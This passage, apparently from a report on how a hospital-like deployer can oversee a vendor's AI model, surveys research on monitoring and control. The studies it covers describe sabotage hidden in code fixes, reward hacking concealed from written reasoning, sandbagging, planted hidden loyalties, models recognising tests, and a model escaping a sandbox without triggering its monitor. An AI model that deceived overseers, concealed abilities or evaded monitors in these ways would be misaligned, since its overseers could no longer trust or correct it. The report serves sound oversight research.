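Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. For each one, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a thorough fix, a medium one and a minimal one, which served as the fallback. Half the time, on average, the agent had secret instructions to put a security hole in the thorough fix. Ten instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each fix, each seeing only the fix and four random files from the project. Always taking the thorough fix solved 29% of the problems but let through a sabotaged fix in 55% of cases. With a 5% target, the method let through sabotage in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems, compared with 12% for the fallback alone.

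The close match between target and result owes more to the adjustment of λ in step 4 than to the overseers. With poor overseers, the method would still meet its target by using the fallback more often. Picking the thorough fix for a random 9% of problems and the minimal fix for the rest, without any overseers, should also let through about 5% sabotage and solve about 13.5% of problems. Compared with this baseline, the overseers raised the share of problems solved by less than one percentage point at the 5% target, and by between 0.3 and 1.2 points across all the targets tested. The overseers did have a hard task, because the security holes resembled ordinary programming choices and each overseer saw little of the project.

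The method was clearly better at adapting to change. When the chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, it stayed within about two points of its target, while an adjustable majority vote went well over. In a text-based game, the method cut the rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 10.9% with a 10% target. With a 5% target the rate was 6.2%, which the researchers attributed to the short run of 100 steps.

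The hospital would have more trouble, because its errors are rare and it learns of them late. If it wants at most one bad letter in a thousand, or four a year, and η is still 0.3, it would take 999 good letters, or three months of output, to cancel one bad one. If λ starts at 0 and λ̄ is 3, the bound for the first year is 15 bad letters rather than four. Delay raises the bound much further. Overman and Bayati show that if the result of each decision arrives up to D decisions late, the bound grows by D. If the hospital needs a month to learn whether a letter was wrong, D is about 330, which makes the guarantee useless for a service that spoils only 20 letters a year.

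The method also counts only the errors that somebody reports. If the hospital never hears about half of them, it could appear to meet its target while sending twice as many bad letters as it intended. Doctors make mistakes too, so the fallback is not perfectly safe. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that real feedback is often sparse or unreliable and that their method is a poor fit for very rare catastrophes. It would suit a deployer whose errors are frequent, minor and quickly discovered, such as a support desk that sees within an hour whether a customer had to write again.

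### How much reasoning customers can read

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a checker that could read it might catch errors that don't show in the answer. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. A monitor that read the model's reasoning was much better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only the model's actions and outputs.

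Customers of the leading vendors mostly can't read a model's reasoning in full. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns a Claude model's full reasoning. Customers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newer models return no summary by default. Customers pay for the full reasoning either way. They also receive an encrypted copy of it, which they can't read, to send back in later turns of a conversation. Some models may refuse if asked to include their reasoning in the answer.

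Customers used to have wider access to Claude's reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. An earlier version of Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation told customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models to contact the sales team, which would grant access in rare cases.

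OpenAI also charges for reasoning without showing it to customers. It offers summaries, but *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, a thread on its developer forum, quotes documentation saying that customers must explicitly request them. In another thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a reply about the older o3 models confirmed that summaries were sometimes missing even when requested, particularly when the model had tools. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download, gives full access to its reasoning, as a user noted in *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, but few small hospitals have the staff to run their own model.

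These options are also for customers who write their own software. The hospital buys a finished product, so the vendor decides whether to request summaries and whether to pass them on.

### When the reasoning leaves things out

Even the full text of a model's reasoning can mislead. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often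 at the end as at the start.

Someone who judged this model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving while it was getting worse. By the earlier arithmetic, someone who read the reasoning perfectly could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. Google's figures come from one small run and probably don't carry over to other models, but a customer cannot find out whether something similar happened when the model it uses was trained.

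A customer who reads only summaries of the model's reasoning can catch even less. The summary can't reveal a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention, and it may leave out one that the reasoning does mention. Without the original reasoning, the customer can't tell which has happened or measure how often. The customer has good reason to check the output when a summary mentions a shortcut, but the absence of anything suspicious is weak evidence that the output is sound.

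Vendors themselves may not know how far to trust a model's reasoning when they release it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at release because the relevant test did not yet exist. Deployers may also have less reasoning to read in future. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's Astra model does some of its reasoning outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

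The patient's record gives the hospital a better way to check discharge letters. Comparing a draft with the record takes longer than reading a summary of the model's reasoning, but it can reveal a missing allergy even if the model never mentioned it.

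## Experiments in which weaker judges check stronger models

The hospital's arithmetic was based on a checker that flags 80% of wrong letters and a doctor who recognises every error it flags. Neither figure came from an experiment. Researchers have measured how often weaker models and busy people catch stronger models' mistakes, and many of the rates they found are much lower.

### Rating both sides

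In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models play four games against each other. In each game, one side was the overseer and the other had instructions to get past it. The games were a hidden-identity party game, a debate before a judge, a hunt for sabotage in a computer program, and a role-played attempt by an AI to escape its developer's control.

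Every model received two ratings per game, one for each role. The researchers used the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((overseen's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

With equal ratings the chance is 50%. If the overseer's rating is 400 points lower, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%.

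A model that is 400 points weaker in general may not be 400 points weaker at a particular game. Engels and colleagues measured general skill with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. They fitted a line for each role in each game to estimate how much each extra point of general skill adds to the game rating. Suppose an overseer is an even match for an opponent of the same general skill, and then faces one 400 points stronger. If the opponent gains half a game point for each general point, the gap in the game is 200 points and the overseer wins 24% of the time. If it gains one and a half, the gap is 600 points and the overseer wins 3% of the time. If extra general skill doesn't help the opponent at all, the overseer still wins 50% of the time.

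The slopes differed a lot between games. Better models were better debate judges, but they were no better at persuading a judge as debaters. In the sabotage game, general skill helped the saboteur much more than the inspector, because stronger saboteurs were more likely to produce a flaw that worked. Their working flaws escaped detection no more often than those of weaker models.

### Oversight in steps

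A weak overseer may do better with intermediate steps. It oversees a slightly stronger model, which, once people trust it, oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

In one example, the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides have equal general skill, and each extra point of general skill adds one game point for either side. If the target is 800 points stronger, overseeing it in a single step leaves the overseer 400 points behind, with a 9% chance of winning. Splitting the gap into two equal steps makes each an even match, so the chance of winning both is 25%. The chance of winning every step rises to 33% with four steps but falls to 27% with eight, because there are more chances to fail. In a game that favours neither side, a single step is best.

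Engels and colleagues applied this method to their fitted lines and chose the best number of steps for a target 400 general points above the first overseer.

| Game | Effect of more general skill | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Hidden identities | Helps both sides, the overseers more | 13.5% |
| Sabotaged code | Helps the saboteur much more | 10.0% |
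| Simulated escape | Helps the monitor, hardly the escaping AI | 9.4% |

A judge could score 50% in debate by tossing a coin, so the debate figure is less encouraging than it looks. The escape game has a favourable slope but the lowest success rate, presumably because the monitor is at a disadvantage even against an equally capable opponent.

All four figures are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no pair was more than 274 points apart. The models are also old. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o, and most of the experiments took place between February and April 2025. A deployer could not use the stepwise method, because each trusted model has to help align the next one, which requires access to the next model's training. The games were harder than the hospital's task in one respect, since a drafting service that omits an allergy is probably not trying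 to deceive anyone.

### Results with newer models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers. The strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a second copy of the strong model read the answer and told the judge whether it agreed and why.

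The critic improved judging in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. One of the three paired Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, compared with Pro's 62.5%, yet the critic raised its judging score by 14 points. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing.

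In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. The critics were no better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. Among the cases that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b judged correctly, it had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues used only tasks with checkable answers. But the result suggests that a hospital's checker should flag specific claims, such as "penicillin allergy, page 140", which a doctor can verify in seconds. If it gives only a suspicion score, the doctor has to search two hundred pages for the problem.

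Judges without this kind of help still do worse as the gap widens. *FormalJudge* (2026) paired four sizes of Qwen-2.5 model as judges with the same four sizes as agents that might deceive them. Accuracy fell substantially as the agents got larger, and prompting the judges to reason step by step did not consistently help. Even the smallest judge was accurate about the largest agents when the method added formal verification, in which software checks statements by strict logical rules. The hospital's nearest equivalent is a rule that compares each dose in the letter with the dose in the record, which works equally well however capable the drafting model is.

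AI developers don't seem to rely on these methods yet. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading developer using them in production, although developers do use related techniques to control AI agents as they run.

### People as reviewers

The final judge in the hospital is a person who knows the service is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied reviewers in this position in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

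In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four hard questions with two possible answers, on medicine, two areas of law, and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave an answer, questioned an AI model about it, and could then change their minds. The model's answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Questioning the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all its answers.

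Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, 192 in all, and people reached the right answer on 72 of them. In 20 of those cases the model changed its answer during the conversation, so the person had little to catch. In 40, or about a fifth of the 192, questioning the model helped the person, often by leading it to contradict itself. The overall accuracy implies that people also finished wrong on roughly 18% of the questions the model had got right.

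Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better when the model was wrong. Telling people about a possible bonus had no significant effect.

The second experiment gave reviewers much better conditions. The researchers paid 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task to work through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research on each. Everyone first saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. That group scored 73% and the others 74%. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

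One likely reason is that a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. Somebody who looks up five claims and confirms four may trust the conclusion more, even though it depended on the fifth. The suggested questions may also have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, though two others did very badly. With only ten people this may be chance, but it suggests an easy precaution. A doctor, for example, could write down the patient's allergies and changed medicines before opening the draft.

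At the hospital, a doctor who has just treated a patient has an advantage that these participants lacked, which is knowing things that are not in the notes. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They found that the people had probably succeeded because they knew things the model did not, and they expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more. Even a better model, though, won't know what the doctor knows but the notes omit. A colleague who signs the letter at the weekend without having met the patient is in a position much closer to that of the participants who lacked such knowledge.

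### How often reviewers catch errors

Other experiments planted errors, or looked for real ones, and counted how many the reviewers caught. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed the output of an AI system that rates videos of teaching. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 29% of errors that were two points off on the rating scale and 55% of those that were four points off. Even when they noticed an error, they rarely revised their own ratings. Their overall catch rate of 44% is slightly worse than in the earlier example, where the doctor caught half of the flagged errors.

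Doctors who edit AI-drafted patient notes may do better than this. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* examined 50 AI drafts similar to the hospital's letters and found six omissions and one invention, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the invention, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One error and six doctors provide little evidence of how often doctors catch inventions. The omissions seem less worrying, because when the same doctors wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time.

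*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A transcript is about the easiest output to check, as in the earlier example of the secretary with a recording. The paper also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, three times the ninety seconds that the hospital's doctor may have.

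Reviewers may also be less careful when they know that software has already checked the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of this "automation bias" in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In older studies of aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlooked problems that an automated system had failed to flag. The bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A small hospital may therefore be able to reduce it at low cost, for example by occasionally planting an error in a draft, intercepting the letter before it goes out, and telling the doctor whether they caught the error.

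### Hiring a strong checker

A weak deployer could pay a rival vendor for a model at least as capable as the one that writes the letters, rather than rely on its own staff or a weak model. The rival's model could then compare every draft with the patient's record.

The cost of doing this is falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at the institute Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If checking one letter against a long record cost a dollar today, the hospital would pay $4,000 in the first year. If the cost kept falling 13-fold a year, checking of the same quality would cost about $300 in the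 second year and $24 in the third.

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. They also find that prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows to less than 5-fold a year two years later.

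A bigger problem for the hospital is that these figures are for a fixed level of skill. If the drafting vendor keeps upgrading its model, a checker that matched it two years ago will be cheap but may no longer match it. To keep up, the hospital would have to keep buying recent models at recent prices. Even so, the bill would probably be small next to the cost of a doctor's time, so I see little reason to think price alone will stop a deployer from using a capable checker.

 

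A cheap model may be enough for this kind of oversight. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), AI models supervised other AI agents and decided when to step in. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model that anyone can download, had the top scores, which were too close to separate. False alarms were fairly common, occurring in 21 of 149 checks (14%) of runs that were going well. At that rate, the hospital's checker would raise about 560 false alarms a year, which would take a doctor 46 hours to review.

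Several checkers together can catch more errors than any one of them alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which would accumulate as a deployer adds checkers.

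### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Using a rival company's model as a checker helps only if it catches errors that the drafting model makes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

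If a checker would have made the same mistake as the model it is checking, it marks the mistake as correct, so the model looks better than it is. Strong checkers can have this problem too. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same vendor.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, separated similarity from accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so simple agreement reveals little. The researchers therefore measured agreement beyond what the two models' accuracy would produce by chance:

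similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and found that all of them gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models became more capable.

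More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. To express what this costs, the researchers calculated how many independent judges would supply as much information as n correlated ones:

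effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For these three judges, that is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. Using judges from different companies didn't help much either, since their error correlation across all the leading models in the study was 0.42, compared with 0.40 for judges from the same company.

Correlated errors can make a checker much less useful to a deployer. Suppose a deployer uses one such judge to check another, and each is wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would disagree with 92% of the other model's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would disagree with only about 40%.

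Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open-weight models (a correlation of 0.07). Those small judges were right just 66% of the time, but by the same calculation one of them would disagree with about 55% of the leading model's errors. That is more than the stronger checker would, so a more capable checker does not always catch more errors. But the small judge would also dispute about 33% of the correct answers, compared with 3.5% for the strong checker. In the hospital, that would mean more than 1,300 false alarms a year instead of about 140. Judging chatbot answers is a different task from checking letters against records, so the hospital's figures could be quite different.

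More careful reasoning may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors, even at a high effort setting. The study could not establish why. The cause could be shared training or unstated conventions in the human marking. If it is the conventions, some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of unclear rules.

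Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of trusted examples. The hospital could do this by collecting letters that the drafting service got wrong and counting how many the new checker flags. Errors that staff invent are less useful because the drafting model did not make them, so there is no particular reason to expect the checker to share them.

Knowing which general model the drafting product uses would also help, but the vendor may not disclose it. A different brand name is weak evidence of a different model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

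The hospital can therefore spend money to narrow the capability gap, and may nearly close it for a task like checking letters against records. But spending does not narrow the access gap, and it adds a second vendor whose model the hospital also cannot inspect and which could change as easily as the first.

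## Experiments in finding hidden behaviour from the outside

A checker compares a letter with the record only on the points somebody chose. It could miss a habit of the drafting service that nobody at the hospital thought to look for, such as repeating whatever the doctor typed even when the rest of the record contradicts it. To learn whether an outsider could discover such a habit, researchers plant one in a model and give the model to testers who don't know what the habit is.

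In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 unwanted behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone can download. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in many of the model's replies. Others appeared only in certain conversations. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who said they did research at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The researchers also trained every model not to admit its behaviour when asked.

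The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial AI model. It could give the target instructions, send it messages and hold long conversations with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, or somewhat under 20,000 words, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran this 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, so each set's overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

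With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three other methods did much better. In the first, the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. In the second, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In the third, the model continues raw text with no conversation format. In the versions that worked, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the method, ran them all, and gave the results to the investigator.

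| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | What a customer would need | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Control of instructions and messages | 35.5% |
| Results of a standard automated audit | The same | 30.9% |
| Starting the reply, with a helper model | Permission to write part of the reply | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | Control of the raw text | 53.2% |
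| Raw text completion, with a helper model | Control of the raw text | 58.0% |
| Steering the model's internals toward honesty | White-box access | 22.3% |

The improvement came from the helper model. When the investigator had the same three methods but had to write its own prompts, it succeeded in 34.5–35.0% of runs, no better than with chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the investigator never used it. When it could write the start of the reply, it often supplied words that the model being investigated would probably have written anyway.

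An indirect method worked on the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the favouritism, because the investigator had no reason to pretend to work at Anthropic. But when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked there. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

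### Why outsiders are not helpless

An outsider with a cheap model and the right interface found more than an insider with the same model and a view of the internals, contrary to what Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access would suggest. On the group of models where tools that read the internals helped most, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while raw text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. The honesty steering in the table did harm because it led models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those reports.

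The results of the comparison partly reflect the investigator's skill. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw readings of a model's internals were too long and noisy for the investigator to use until the researchers filtered them. A specialist might get more from the raw readings. None of the white-box tools retrained the model, although retraining is probably the most useful thing that white-box access allows.

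The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A deployer cannot know which group its vendor's model resembles. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside tests detected a narrow hidden loyalty only when the testers already knew whom the model favoured.

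### Which methods a customer can use

Whether a customer can use the three best methods depends on the interface, which the vendor controls. The first method, starting the model's reply for it, requires an interface that accepts a partly written reply. The other two require control of the raw text, including the hidden markers that separate the speakers, and customers don't have that control if the interface accepts only a list of messages. Vendors can set different rules for different models and change them, so a customer has to test the exact model it uses. The quickest way is to send one request with a half-written reply and see whether the service continues it, starts afresh or returns an error. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers can use all three methods.

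A customer without these methods is closer to 35.5% than to 58%. The customer could still have a helper model write hundreds of varied messages to send in ordinary chat, which might recover some of the difference, but none of the 13 toolsets consisted of that alone. The closest was the standard automated audit, which lowered the overall success rate. It used another AI to expand 106 prepared scenarios into conversations and gave the investigator the 50 most worrying ones.

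That audit made the investigator worse at finding a concern for animal welfare, which it found in 37 of 64 runs with the audit and 60 of 64 without it. The audit's scenarios were mostly about high-stakes sabotage. After reading the summaries, the investigator pursued themes from the scenarios, such as self-preservation, and questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without the audit. But the audit helped with models that defer to users who are wrong. The investigator found that behaviour in 41 of 64 runs with the audit, compared with 17 without it. The hospital should worry about its model deferring to a mistaken doctor. Single questions often miss this behaviour because it shows up over several turns of conversation.

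If the hospital's product accepts only patient records, staff cannot write instructions or hold a conversation with the model, so they cannot reach even the 35.5% this way. They would have to put their questions into the form of records. To test for deference, for example, they could take 30 old records, change the doctor's final note in each so that it contradicts the medication chart, and see which version each draft repeats.

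### Is anything hidden at all?

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and the researchers knew what it was. A deployer doesn't know whether its vendor's model has one, and a list of ten guesses looks much the same either way, so someone has to test each guess. If the hospital tested ten guesses on 30 letters each, at five minutes a letter, a doctor would need 25 hours.

Repeating the investigation makes the right guess harder to identify. Ordinary chat found deference in 17 of 64 runs, or about 27% of the time. If each run had that chance, ten runs would find it at least once about 95% of the time. But the hospital would then have up to 100 guesses to test, without knowing which was right.

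The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran an experiment closer to the deployer's problem. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that conceal their abilities by performing worse on a test than they can. One team prepared five models, two that concealed their abilities on at least one test and three that were honest. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were concealing their abilities.

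The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two concealing models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they had two of the five right. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average, and trusting every model would get three right but miss both concealing models.

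False alarms were the main problem. The first team had given some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, and the testers mistook these for signs of concealment. Measurements of internal activity correctly pointed to one concealing model but also raised false alarms, and the testers struggled to decide which readings to trust. In an earlier trial with simpler models, reading transcripts and varying prompts had mostly worked, although one concealing model went undetected there too.

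Training was the most effective method. One correct worked example from the test was enough to restore a concealing model's full performance. Examples from other tests did not work, nor did training the models to refuse less. Some honest models also improved with an example, so a tester who sees a score go up can't be sure whether the model was hiding something or has just learned something.

Few customers could replicate this, because it requires fine-tuning the model, which buyers of a finished product can seldom do. Outside assessors with deeper access might be able to, which is one reason for deployers to want them.

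The hospital has little reason to care whether a drafting model conceals some dangerous skill, which matters more to whoever decides on the model's release. But the false alarms are a warning for the hospital too. If a doctor notices that the service writes strangely formal letters for patients over 80, the formality might be a sign of a serious fault or just a quirk. The hospital can find out which only by comparing those letters with the records.

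### What planted behaviours cannot show

Researchers planted the hidden behaviours in both experiments, so neither shows how often commercial models have them. If AuditBench's investigator examined a commercial model and found nothing, the deployer could not work out from the 35.5% success rate alone how likely the model was to have a hidden behaviour. The deployer would also need to know how common such behaviours are in commercial models and how closely they resemble the planted ones.

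The planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because they came from narrow extra training. As Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge, such training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault that develops over the whole of training could be more diffuse. The planted behaviours may also be harder to find, because both research groups trained models specifically to defeat testers, which would be strange for an ordinary vendor to do. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that reasons about how to conceal a behaviour might reveal it in its written reasoning, which their models could not do. The main results of both studies rest on one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the concealment game involved ten models and one team of testers. These samples show that skilled people can fail, but they are too small to estimate how often.

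Most errors in the hospital's letters, such as a model leaving out one allergy in fifty, are probably not hidden behaviour in this sense. AuditBench is still useful as a guide to searching for them. The hospital could have a cheap model write widely varied questions, and avoid relying on a ready-made list to decide what to look for.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing a model from the outside assumes that it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested, and the evidence for that assumption has been getting weaker. AISI, which tests leading models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) with a technical report on 2 December 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend.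 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on that suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier models often mentioned a possible test, carried on with the task and later reasoned as if the situation were real. There is some evidence that suspicion does affect what Mythos 5.2 does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), Anthropic examined the model's internals during its own automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or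 no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The first would make the model look better than it is in a deployer's tests, and the second would make it look worse.

The first case is the dangerous one for the hospital, and its effect on the earlier arithmetic is easy to work out. Suppose the model recognises a share r of tests, writes a perfect letter whenever it does, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only the remaining tests provide any evidence, so after m clean tests the limit on the failure rate becomes:

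p ≈ 3 ÷ (m × (1 − r))

If r were 96%, only 12 of the hospital's 300 tests would count. The shortcut is rough for so few tests, so this limit comes from the exact formula: 22%, or about 880 bad letters a year instead of 40. Srivastava's theorem describes this gap between tests and use, which arises here because the model itself can distinguish them.

That is a worst case, and nobody has shown that a commercial model behaves like this when it drafts hospital letters. AISI's figure comes from an alignment test, which may look very little like a request for a discharge summary. The difference between tests and use also matters, because test results would still be a fair guide if a model suspected a test equally often in both and behaved equally well each time it did.

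A customer usually can't find out whether its model suspected a test. In the study by Souly and colleagues, a pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases with its reasoning switched on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. AISI found no mentions by GPT-5, but it had no access to GPT-5's reasoning and so had much less text to search. Most customers can't see the reasoning of any model they buy. Even with full access, the lack of a mention proves little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

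### What the same study found about monitoring

Deployers who let an AI agent act on their systems often rely on a second model to monitor it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

In an AISI experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning, much as a customer would. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The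 monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

Reading a model's written reasoning may help less than it used to, because a model that can do more without writing anything down leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems, without written working, that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any earlier model had solved this way would take about six minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

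### Are tests built from real work harder to recognise?

OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations made tests much harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 directly whether it was being tested, it identified 98.9–100% of traditional test runs as tests, depending on the type, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. For replayed conversations, the share it called tests and two other measures of test awareness were each within 2.6 times their rates in real use. A deployer such as a hospital could imitate this method with last year's records.

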